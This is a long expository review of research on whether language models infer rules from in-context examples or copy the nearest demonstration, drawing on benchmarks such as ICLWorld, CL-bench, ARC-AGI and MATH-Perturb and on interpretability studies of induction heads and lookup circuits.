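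Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Niu and colleagues measured how much of this stream the models used to carry the token they were about to give as their answer. The amount rose early in training, as the models began to learn in context, then fell and levelled off. Models also got better at in-context tasks as they came to use the same part of the stream for different tasks. We would expect this sharing if one general procedure handled all the tasks, but separate procedures could also put their answers in the same part of the stream.

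### Learning a grammar from strings

A formal language is a set of strings that obey fixed rules, called a grammar. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model several invented formal languages. The first puts valid strings in the prompt, separated by marks such as semicolons, and the second fine-tunes the model on the same strings. Neither includes any instructions. In one grammar, the smallest pieces are 31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 87 or 987, and further rules fix the orders in which they can combine.

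To test what a model had learned, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to valid strings and to strings with a single mistake, such as 635 where the grammar requires 645. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a model that always ranks the valid string higher scores 1.

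All 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning did better in most models even when both methods used the same number of strings. The better models had clearly learned part of an unfamiliar grammar from a prompt, but they often failed to notice when a string had only one wrong symbol.

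Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages, without showing them any new strings. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well here, and both generalised well only to the language with one changed rule.

This apparently serious limit doesn't suggest mimicry, because even a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no information about the new language's rules and should treat many of its strings as mistakes. A test of whether models had learned the grammar would keep the rules fixed and use longer or more deeply nested strings.

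The choice of symbols mattered too. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that had hardly appeared in training, in-context learning was at its worst, while fine-tuning was less affected. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' findings on copying. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that differences in exposure to the same tokens during training may also explain why some newer models did worse than older ones from the same family, such as Llama-3.1-8B compared with Llama-2-7B. They tested only base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions.

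### When the examples fit several rules

Sometimes a model fails because the examples fit more than one rule, as the three sums without a carry do. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The rule could be to name the capital or to name the largest city, so both Washington and New York are reasonable answers. Examples that pair Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out the capital.

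The researchers tested this by asking models to name the sport that went with a country or the person who went with a company. No instruction explained the connection. For each task, they wrote ten ambiguous pairs, which several rules could explain, and ten identifying pairs, which pointed more clearly to one rule. They drew two, four or eight examples from one of these sets and always asked questions from the same list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two Qwen models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights.

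| Task and number of examples | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| Sports, 4 | 15.1 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| Sports, 8 | 16.4 | 55.9 | 20.2 | 60.2 |
| People, 2 | 73.5 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 94.0 |
| People, 4 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 93.1 |
| People, 8 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 64.8 | 84.5 |

Identifying examples gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every row. On sports, going from two to eight identifying examples raised accuracy a great deal, while adding ambiguous ones barely changed it. On people, the gap stayed level for the smaller model and narrowed slightly for the larger one, although Tong and colleagues say that it generally widened as the number of examples grew. The larger model also did worse with eight examples of people than with two, whether they were identifying or ambiguous, so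 ambiguity doesn't explain the drop. Each set had only ten pairs, so a few odd ones could affect the results.

A wrong answer after ambiguous examples isn't evidence of mimicry. A model that answers New York has found a rule that fits everything in the prompt, just not the rule the experimenter intended. To count that answer as a failure to learn, we would have to show that the examples ruled it out.

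*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports the same experiment again, so that result doesn't count as a second confirmation. The paper also adds a more controlled experiment. The task was to work out whether a hidden operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication, using arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 16. For the inputs 0 and 0, all three operations give 0, so this example can't reveal which one is meant. Of the 289 possible pairs of inputs, 242 give three different answers. The researchers trained small models from scratch and varied the share of examples that came from those 242.

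When every example was informative, the models' average error was 18% after four examples and 1.4% after 16. When only a quarter were informative, the error after 16 examples was 29%. Those 16 would have included about four informative ones, yet the error was higher than with four informative examples alone, so the uninformative examples seem to have made the others harder to use. An ideal statistical reasoner given the same mixture would have had an error of about 1%. The models had trained mostly on informative examples, which may be why they did so poorly with the mixture.

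Tong and colleagues also gave Qwen3-235B examples of three-digit additions written with a multiplication sign but answered with the sum. The model's confidence in the right digits started low and recovered as the number of examples increased towards 50. When each example used a randomly chosen wrong symbol, its confidence stayed low and unstable. The first result shows that examples can override a symbol's usual meaning, but they only selected an operation the model had already learned, and the test used one fixed question.

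### Invented laws, games and manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use knowledge that they can't have memorised. Experts wrote 500 long documents with new content, such as the legal system of an imaginary country, new programming languages and manuals for unfamiliar products. Models then answered 1,899 questions about them. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the questions. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

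The low scores partly reflect strict grading. Each question has a checklist averaging about 17 requirements, and an answer has to meet all of them. A model that met each requirement 96% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail about half of the questions. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but fully solved 22.6% of the questions.

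Many of the missed requirements concerned the form or procedure of the answer rather than its facts, and had little to do with understanding new material. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model has to check a log for missing events. If an event number is skipped, the document requires the answer to include the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that finds the gap but leaves out the phrase fails. Among the answers that missed a single requirement, about three-quarters missed one of this kind.

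*CL-bench* also mostly tests whether models follow stated rules. Zhong and colleagues traced the requirements about form and procedure back to the documents and found that 71.6% came from an explicit statement and only 2.0% from an example that the model had to generalise. A low score is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model can infer a rule from examples.

One of the benchmark's four categories comes closer. Its documents contain experimental data, observations or simulated environments, and Dou and colleagues say that it requires models to discover patterns, whereas the others require them to apply what the document says. The models solved only 11.8% of these questions on average, graded with the same strict checklists. But this category also has the longest documents, averaging about 17,000 tokens, and some of its questions ask a model to reason about a simulation, which need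 not involve finding a rule. The lower score may reflect any of these differences.

Zhong and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 28.1% by having it list every requirement it could find in the document, then answer, check the answer and repair it. The model's lists included 94.4% of the requirements about form and procedure, so it could usually find these but didn't reliably act on them. The method helped less in the category with data and simulations, where the score rose from 18.2% to 21.2%. That is about six more questions out of roughly 200, a difference small enough to be chance. The models in both papers are several generations behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

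### Grid puzzles with no instructions

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, fits the question much better. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to slide each object until it hits a wall. The solver isn't told the rule, and the puzzles used for official scores aren't public.

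GPT-4o, one of the models de Wynter tested, solved only about 5% of the original puzzles. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model solved about three-quarters of them, and a larger share with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained that version on many of the public practice puzzles, so its training had covered the format and the common kinds of rule. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve about three-quarters of it.

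These scores are good evidence that newer models can infer a rule from a few examples. The puzzles have too many possible answers for guessing to work, and copying one of the example grids would almost always give a wrong answer. Chollet designed the puzzles around familiar, basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but the solver has to find the right combination from the examples.

Reasoning models can also do something that the models in de Wynter's experiment couldn't: write down a possible rule, check it against each example and try another if it fails. The scores therefore measure what a model can do with a long written search, not what it would learn from the same examples if it had to answer at once.

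A correct grid doesn't prove that the model found the intended rule, because the grader checks only the output. Suppose the rule is to recolour the largest shape, and in every grid the largest shape is also the only one that touches the edge. A model that recolours whatever touches the edge will get full marks. The puzzles also don't systematically make the test grid larger or more complicated than the examples, so a high score doesn't show whether the model's rule would still work on harder problems. An experimenter could check both by taking puzzles that a model has solved and asking it to apply the same rule to several new grids, including some that are much larger and some where the largest shape doesn't touch the edge.

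## Do models copy the nearest example or apply its rule?

Models do both, and stronger models depend less on copying. In a benchmark from November 2026, four weaker models succeeded 85% of the time when repeating computer tasks they had been shown, but only 46% of the time when the details of the tasks changed. The two strongest models' success rates fell much less. Other experiments are harder to interpret, often because copying would still have solved the new problem, or because the example's method would not have solved it.

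An experimenter can test whether a model is copying or applying a rule by keeping the rule fixed and making the problem less like the demonstration in steps. Suppose someone demonstrates a rule by rewriting "your order has shipped" as "yOUR ORDER HAS SHIPPED". If the model gets the same message, it can copy the demonstrated answer. If it gets a different message, it needs the rule, and if that message is in an unfamiliar program, it also has to work out how to use the program. A model that only copies does well only on problems close to the demonstration. These changes need not make the problem longer or harder, so if performance drops, mistakes in carrying out the rule are a less likely explanation than they are on long sums.

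*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) drew a similar distinction between exemplar-based generalisation, which relies on similarity to the examples, and rule-based generalisation. Small models trained on artificial data were almost entirely exemplar-based when generalising from their prompts. A language model trained on ordinary text was "surprisingly rule-based", and larger models were more so. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested models on tasks that depend on sentence structure and found large differences between them. Training data and methods explained these differences better than size did, and models trained on code generalised better.

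### The same task with new details

In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 160 tasks, 110 on a computer and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has a goal and an arbitrary rule about how to reach it. The model either reads the rule or watches a video of a person following it, and the video never states the rule. The researchers built all the programs and recorded all the videos themselves, so the tasks could not have been in the models' training data.

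Every task comes with three versions of its rule. For example, a task might be to rewrite three customers' notification drafts. One version puts the first letter in lower case and the rest in capitals, another capitalises only the first letter, and the third capitalises every word. All three start from the same situation, so a model that does the same thing whatever the rule can satisfy at most one version.

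As a control, three of the models received only the goal. They succeeded on 3% to 8% of 37 sampled computer tasks and on none of 17 robot tasks. Their few successes were lucky guesses. For instance, when merging conflicting records, all three kept the newest value in each field, which happened to be the rule.

The benchmark tests each rule at up to three distances from the demonstration: in the demonstrated situation, on a new instance of the task in the same program, and in a different program with another layout and style. The table shows how many of 13 computer tasks each model completed at the first two distances.

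| Model | Video, same situation | Video, new instance | Written rule, same situation | Written rule, new instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

After models saw a video, their success rate fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points when the instance changed. The four weaker models accounted for 20 of the 23 lost successes, and their success rate fell from 84.6% to 46.2%. When models had a written rule instead, which contains no actions to copy, their success rate hardly changed, so the new instances were probably no harder than the old ones. This is good evidence that the weaker models had often been repeating the actions they saw.

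But they may still have understood the rule. On new instances, the weaker models succeeded 46% of the time after a video and 54% of the time when they could read the rule, so most of their failures after a video would probably have happened even with the written rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the exception, completing seven new instances with a written rule and only two after a video.

The two strongest models may also have copied when copying was enough. Both completed all 13 tasks after seeing a video of the same situation, but only 11 and 10 with the written rule. Unlike the weaker models, they could still do most of the tasks when repeating the actions no longer worked.

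There were only 13 tasks, and each model seems to have tried each task once per condition. Each task changes a model's score by 7.7 points, so the strongest models' losses of one and two tasks could easily be chance. The overall fall is too large to be chance, with a 95% interval from 16.7 to 43.6 points. But all 13 tasks were easy, because the videos for harder tasks showed only part of the work.

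The strongest models also applied rules in unfamiliar programs. After watching a video demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 29 of 37 tasks in the same program and 30 in a different one, while GPT-6 Astra completed 28 and 27. Repeating the demonstrated clicks would not have worked in the new programs because the layout was different. The weaker models improved from about 20% to 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some of the new programs being easier to navigate. If they are right, the easier programs may also have hidden a small loss in the strongest models.

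### Following three different rules

GPT-6 Astra completed 75.7% of the 37 computer tasks under one version of the rule, but only 37.8% under all three. Liu and colleagues conclude that testing one rule per task overestimates how reliably a model follows rules. They are right, but 75.7% was the model's best result. It scored 48.6% under each of the other two versions, so it could not have completed more than 48.6% of the tasks under all three.

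GPT-6 Astra completed 28, 18 and 18 tasks under the three versions. It completed 14 tasks under all three, when the most it could have managed given those totals was 18. So the combined score is low mainly because two versions were harder for it, and much less because it succeeded on different tasks each time. The 14 tasks are also good evidence of rule-following, because the model changed its behaviour to fit three different rules on instances it had not seen demonstrated. It could not have done that by habit or by repeating the recorded actions.

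Some rules may have been easier because they matched goals the models had already learned in training. In the number puzzle 2048, models succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximise the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. So training can help a model apply a rule even when the examples show which rule to use.

Before each run, a separate copy of the model answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. GPT-6 Astra got 97.3% of these questions right for computer tasks but completed only 57.7% of the matching runs. For robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. In one robot run, the model identified the right colour order for four blocks but couldn't get the first block to settle in its box and gave up. As with long sums, failure to finish does not show that a model lacks the rule.

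Still, picking a rule from a list is easier than working it out, so 97.3% probably overstates how often GPT-6 Astra would have found the rule unaided. In the main experiment, only 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs earned any credit for the steps that involved the rule. In the rest, it either never reached those steps or got them wrong, and the scores don't show which.

### Five distances from a programming problem

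Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, used finer steps. They started with 64 competitive programming problems, in which a program has to pass a set of tests, and wrote or selected further problems that were progressively less similar to each one. In one original problem, cells in a maze two cells wide turn to lava and back, and the program must report after each change whether the maze can still be crossed. The closest variations keep the problem but ask for the program in C++ instead of Python, or turn the maze into two railway lines with segments that close for maintenance. A less similar problem asks for the fewest buses needed to travel between two cities, which is also a problem about networks but needs a different method.

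The researchers tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with the original problem and its solution as a worked example. They also trained two versions of the model on the same 64 problems. They fine-tuned one on the solutions and trained the other by reinforcement learning, rewarding each program that passed the tests. To compare them fairly, the researchers chose the point in training at which each version solved about 60% of the original problems. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

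| Problem to solve | No example | Worked example in prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 26 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| The original, in C++ | 24 | 57 | 41 | 54 |
| The original with a new story | 29 | 63 | 31 | 38 |
| Another from the same family | 24 | 17 | 19 | 33 |
| An unrelated problem | 22 | 10 | 22 | 35 |

Zhang and colleagues call in-context learning "strong but fragile". It gave the best results on all three forms of the original problem, but beyond those, models scored lower with an example than without one. Fine-tuning helped much less when the story changed, while reinforcement learning still helped somewhat at every distance from the original problem.

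The strong result when only the story changed is weaker evidence of applying a rule than it looks, because the original Python program still passed every test and the model could have copied it. This may be why the model did slightly better with a new story than in C++, where it had to translate the program. The new story does test whether the model notices that the railway problem is the maze problem with different wording. With code-only examples, a hint that the two problems had the same solution raised the score from 64% to 72%. Adding pseudocode, a plain outline of the program, as well raised it to 80%.

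The model was also not very good at copying. Given a correct solution to the exact problem it had to solve, it passed only 65% of the time. Telling it that the problem was the same made almost no difference.

The fragile part of the result isn't clear evidence of mimicry, because the more distant problems did not share the example's algorithm. The families were broad enough that a geometry problem could match one in number theory, so even a model that had learned the demonstrated method perfectly might not be able to use it. The experiment did not include problems at an intermediate distance, where the same method works but the program has to change. Copying and applying a rule would give different results on those problems.

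The comparison with training also favours prompting on questions close to the example and disadvantages it on distant ones. Each prompt contained the right example for its question, while the trained models had to rely on what they had retained from all 64. On unrelated questions, the prompt still contained the example, which a user could have left out. In a repeat with an 8-billion-weight model, an example raised the score on unrelated problems from 3% to 13% rather than lowering it.

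Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that fine-tuned models can fail to reverse a simple relation they trained on. In some cases, models generalised better when the same information was in the prompt instead.

*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment that varied how close the demonstrations were to the test problem within the same task. The experiment used an unusual model that reasons in its internal state. On an ordering task of length eight, the model solved none of 24 problems when all the demonstrations were shorter, and 12 when one of them had length eight. On a task with structures nested five deep, it solved 15 of 24 after seeing only shallower ones, so the same model may need a close example for one task but not for another.

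### When the demonstrated method stops working

The clearest way to tell whether a model is copying is to change a problem slightly so that the demonstrated method no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this to 279 difficult competition problems and tested models from 2024 on them. In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The wording is similar, but the answer is 1/36, because only two of the six possible orders put the middle person second.

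The researchers also wrote an easier variation of each problem, which the original method still solved. They then gave models the original problem and its solution as a single worked example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% on the easier variations and from 39% to 49% on the harder ones. GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 77% and from 39% to 43%. A model that copied the example would show this pattern, and so would one that understood the method, because the original method doesn't work on the harder variations.

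Huang and colleagues therefore looked for problems that a model solved without the example and got wrong with it. For OpenAI's o1-mini, these made up 24 of its 60 errors on the harder variations, which the researchers took as evidence that the example had misled it. However, o1-mini also solved 24 problems with the example that it had got wrong without it. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some will change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, even when the prompt stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved the altered seating problem in only 10 of 20 attempts. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the 24 errors came from copying.

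### Do many examples lead to learning?

Chung and colleagues make the strongest claim for learning. Based on prompts with up to 128 worked examples, they argue that models, especially reasoning models, learn procedures rather than only matching the question to similar examples.

Their main evidence is that similar examples help on some tasks and hurt on others. For each question, they selected examples whose questions were either most or least similar in meaning. Similar examples worked better for sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories, where the nearest example often has the right label. But on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, similar examples worked worse than dissimilar or unselected ones.

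This shows that matching is a poor strategy for reasoning problems, but models may still use it. In Chung and colleagues' illustration, the question is about a right-angled triangle with two sides of 60 and 80. The most similar example uses triangles with 60-degree angles, where one side is half the length of another, and that shortcut doesn't work here. They say such examples do harm because the model tends to reuse the steps, as it would if it were copying.

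Adding more worked examples also had mixed effects. Models without a separate reasoning stage, including one with 70 billion weights, gave unstable results and often got worse. Reasoning models generally improved on mathematics. On geometry, Qwen3-14B gained seven points, all between 64 and 128 examples, while GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76% throughout. On detective stories, GPT-5.2 rose from 81% to 86%, while Qwen3-14B fell from 76% to 73%.

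*From Harm to Help* reports the opposite for examples chosen for their similarity to each question. Five reasoning models all did worse with worked examples than without them. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The exam has only 30 problems, so the smaller drops amount to about two problems. The two papers agree that similar examples can hurt, and similarity may also explain why they disagree about whether reasoning models benefit from more examples.

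Chung and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters, using five random orders of the same examples. Accuracy on classification varied little between orders, but on reasoning tasks it varied more as the number of examples grew. They compare this to a course that works better when the topics come in a sensible sequence. But a model that copied the last examples would also be sensitive to order. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the trend is weak in their repeat with new examples. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, the standard deviation was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128.

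### Wrong solutions that help

Chung and colleagues found that models can score higher when their worked examples are their own wrong solutions than when they are correct solutions from the dataset. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that models learn an algorithm from worked examples. On geometry, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36% with 16 of its own wrong solutions and 24% with 16 correct ones from the dataset. With 90 examples, the scores were 36% and 33%. Qwen2.5-14B also did better with its own wrong solutions, by one to three points. Models also scored higher with only their own correct solutions than with the dataset's.

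They conclude that models learn best from examples they can easily understand, and compare this to teaching a pupil at the right level. But if the examples mainly taught procedures, we would expect correct solutions to work clearly better than wrong ones, even though wrong ones contain some correct steps. A simpler explanation is that a model does best when it writes in its own style, and the dataset's solutions lead it to write in a different one. In that case, the examples affect how the model writes more than what it knows, much as examples with wrong labels can still show it the form of an answer.

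The advantage of familiar solutions wasn't consistent either. On number theory, Qwen3-8B scored 86% with 16 solutions from a stronger model and 84% with 16 of its own. With 128 solutions, it scored 81% with the stronger model's and 89% with its own. If Qwen3-8B had been unable to understand the stronger model's solutions, it should have done worse with them even at 16.

The test that gave every example the steps from the first doesn't settle the question either. With 128 examples, Qwen3-8B lost only 1.3 points, about half as much as Qwen3-14B. Chung and colleagues also report that Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less reasoning on geometry with 128 examples than with 16. It could have absorbed the procedures, or it could equally have been imitating shorter solutions. These results are consistent with some learning but don't rule out matching, and none of the experiments keeps a procedure fixed while making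 the question less similar to the examples.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that strong models doing mathematics mostly ignore the content of the examples and use them only for the format of the answer. That would fit GPT-5.2's flat geometry scores, but it would not explain why closely matched examples do harm, since a model that ignored their content would not be misled by it.

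*From Harm to Help* gives better evidence that models can use the strategy in an example. In its method, the model first compares the example with the new question and writes down which ideas carry over. It then solves the question from those notes, without the example's solution to copy. On the AIME, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34% with no example to 48%. The extra stages also use more computation, but the method did better than alternatives that only added computation. It helped OpenAI's o1-mini much less, by 2.7 points.

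## What do models' internal computations show?

Researchers have found several separate mechanisms for using examples in the models they have examined, not one general learning algorithm. The mechanisms they have traced best in language models find a label in the prompt or extract a number to add. Small models can acquire real learning procedures when researchers train them to, but those procedures mostly work on functions like the ones used in training.

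A model's behaviour alone can't always show which procedure it is running, just as receipts weren't enough to tell the two cash registers apart. Researchers can also record and change every number a language model computes, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of layers containing attention heads. Each head picks out earlier tokens and brings information from them to the current one. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a fact from the model's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Ablation replaces a component's output, often with an average, to see what the model can no longer do. Steering adds numbers to the model's internal state, often ones recorded on another prompt, to see whether they produce a particular behaviour.

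### Fitting a line

A transformer is easier to interpret when we know exactly what it trained on. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. A small transformer trains from scratch on prompts that contain example inputs with their outputs, followed by one last input. Every prompt uses a newly drawn function, so the model has to work out the last output from the examples. Transformers trained this way do well on a range of regression tasks, where the output is a number.

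One way to solve such a task is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. Suppose the rule is y = wx and the first guess is w = 0. If we measure the error as half the sum of (wxᵢ − yᵢ)² over the examples, one step of size η changes the guess to

w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x becomes

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head can compute the same sum. It multiplies each earlier token's "value" by a score for how well that token's "key" matches the current token's "query", then adds the results. If the value is yᵢ, the key is xᵢ and the query is x, the total multiplied by η is the prediction after one gradient step. This works exactly only in simplified attention that skips the usual rescaling of the scores.

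For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = 2x. With η = 0.1, the first step moves w from 0 to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3, but the right answer is 6. A second layer can take another step using the remaining errors, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, research by Akyürek, von Oswald and others showed that transformers can represent gradient descent, and found that trained transformers did compute gradient-based algorithms. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rival argument that transformers must be using second-order methods, which use the error's curvature as well as its gradient.

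The formula for a single gradient step adds up the answers in the examples, giving the most weight to those whose inputs best match the new one. A single gradient step is therefore also a way of copying from similar examples, so finding one inside a model wouldn't show that the model had gone beyond matching.

A more basic objection is that a construction shows that attention can carry out an algorithm, but not that language models do so. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that such constructions assume weights of a specific form. It also reports an analysis showing that when each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models, the construction carries out a version of gradient descent that may never reach the best solution. The trained transformers are better evidence, but they were trained only on regression problems, while language models learn mostly from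 ordinary text.

### One algorithm or two?

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on yes-or-no rules about strings of zeros and ones. For example, the answer might be yes only if the second and seventh digits are 1 and the sixth is 0. With 28-digit strings and 69 examples, the transformer got every answer right, while copying the answer from the most similar example was right 81% of the time.

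The same method failed on another family of rules, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain hidden digits are 1. With two hidden digits out of ten and 139 examples, the transformer scored 54%, barely above guessing. An ordinary small network trained by gradient descent became almost perfect with about the same number of examples. So the examples contained enough information to learn the rule, but the transformer hadn't acquired a general substitute for training a network.

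The researchers also tried prompts that began with a teaching sequence, the shortest list of examples that only one rule fits. Transformers trained on these prompts gave perfect answers straight after the sequence, but did badly on ordinary prompts. Transformers trained on ordinary prompts needed more examples and couldn't benefit from a teaching sequence. A transformer trained on both kinds did nearly as well as possible on each.

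Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that this last model had learned two algorithms and chose between them according to the examples. That is plausible, but their evidence is the model's scores. A single procedure that eliminates every rule the examples contradict would also score well on both kinds of prompt. To show that the model had learned two algorithms, the researchers would have had to find both inside it.

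### How training decides between recall and learning

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found different algorithms inside a small, two-layer transformer that predicted the next item in a sequence of ten symbols. Each sequence followed a table that gave the chance of every symbol coming after every other.

When the training data used only a few tables, the model learned to identify which table a sequence came from and recall that table, so it couldn't handle sequences from a new one. When the data used many tables, the model learned to look back at what had followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt, which works for any table. When the number of tables was in between, the model learned the general method first and later replaced it with recall.

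The researchers cut one connection in the model at a time and measured how its predictions changed. Recall and the general method depended on different circuits, or sets of connected components. This is a small-scale example of the difference between task recognition and task learning. The variety of the training data and the length of training determined whether this model used recall or the general method.

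Goddard and colleagues tested how much of a family of functions a transformer must be trained on before it can handle the rest. A linear function of ten inputs has ten weights, which we can picture as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested them on every direction. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well mainly on functions inside the training range. At larger angles, they did about equally well on all functions, even those almost opposite to the centre of the range.

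That is real generalisation, but over a small gap, because the models had trained on most of the family and each function left out is the exact reverse of one in training. The directions within 120 degrees of a fixed one make up about 94% of the total in ten dimensions and 75% in three. The threshold was about the same in both cases, so the result doesn't require many dimensions.

Given only a few examples of a function from the range they were trained on, the specialised models predicted better than ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, because training had already narrowed down the likely functions. Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which transformers failed on functions at right angles to all those in training. *Learning to grok* (2024) likewise found that models trained on too few tasks in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, didn't generalise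 to new ones.

### Heads for recognising and learning

The best-known mechanism in language models is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. After "Sentiment: positive" and "Sentiment: negative", an induction head at the next "Sentiment:" attends to "positive" and "negative". This copying is enough to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the larger Pythia models could do almost perfectly.

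In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for the attention heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing the labels. They scored every head in Llama-3-8B on seven classification datasets. Recognition heads were those whose output pointed most strongly towards the set of possible labels, and learning heads were those that favoured the correct label over the others.

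Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were possible labels, whether correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, as the model more often chose the wrong label.

These results partly follow from how the researchers chose the heads. Removing the heads that push hardest towards the label words would be expected to produce fewer label words. In a more informative test, the researchers put the letters in the examples in random order, so the examples no longer showed which text went with which label. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads still did great damage.

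The researchers also added the heads' recorded outputs to prompts that had no examples. On classification, the recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level the model reached with examples, while the learning heads' outputs helped less. The learning heads' outputs helped more when the task was to write a positive or negative film review. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads, so they seem to help the model find the possible answers more than choose the right one.

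The name "learning heads" may overstate what these heads do. They attended mostly to the new question rather than the examples, so with ordinary labels they may have been performing a classification the model could already do. They also varied a lot from one dataset to another. "Recognition" here also means only identifying that the answer must be "positive" or "negative", which is much less than identifying a procedure.

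### How a model learns that "foo" means good

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced what happens when the labels are arbitrary. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion weights up to twelve sentences labelled with words such as "foo" and "bar", then asked for the label of a new one. The computation has two main steps:

1. **Storing.** In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the category of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the label that follows it.
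2. **Reading.** In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare the category of the new sentence with the stored ones and copy the label that matches.

Other heads make the most recent label less likely, which stops the model from simply repeating it. Gao and Gao describe the whole process as a lookup, with "no step that resembles a gradient update".

The researchers tested these steps by replacing one sentence in the prompt with one from the opposite category, which shifted the model's preference between the labels. In Qwen3-4B, copying the outputs of just twenty reading heads from the changed prompt into the original one reproduced about 60% of the shift. Swapping in a different sentence from the same category had little effect. The model was therefore matching sentences by category rather than wording, which goes beyond the shallowest kind of copying.

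But the lookup depends on categories the model already has. The model failed on some rules, including rules about the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained. It had no clear internal signal for these categories at the point where it had to answer. When the researchers added a category signal to the labels by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. This supports Wang, Wang and colleagues' view that success with meaningless labels is mostly lookup.

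The circuit also helps explain why larger models follow flipped labels more. When "good" and "bad" are swapped, the examples pull the model toward the swapped labels, while the words' meanings pull it toward the original ones. In the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights, the two pulls were about equal. In the 8-billion-weight version, both were stronger, but the pull from meaning was 73% as strong as the pull from the examples.

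Even for a task this simple, the mechanism is spread across many attention heads. With 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads working normally at the final token, the model kept about 60% of its preference for the right label. Gao and Gao needed 189 to match or exceed the full model. No single head made much difference, so an experimenter who removed heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

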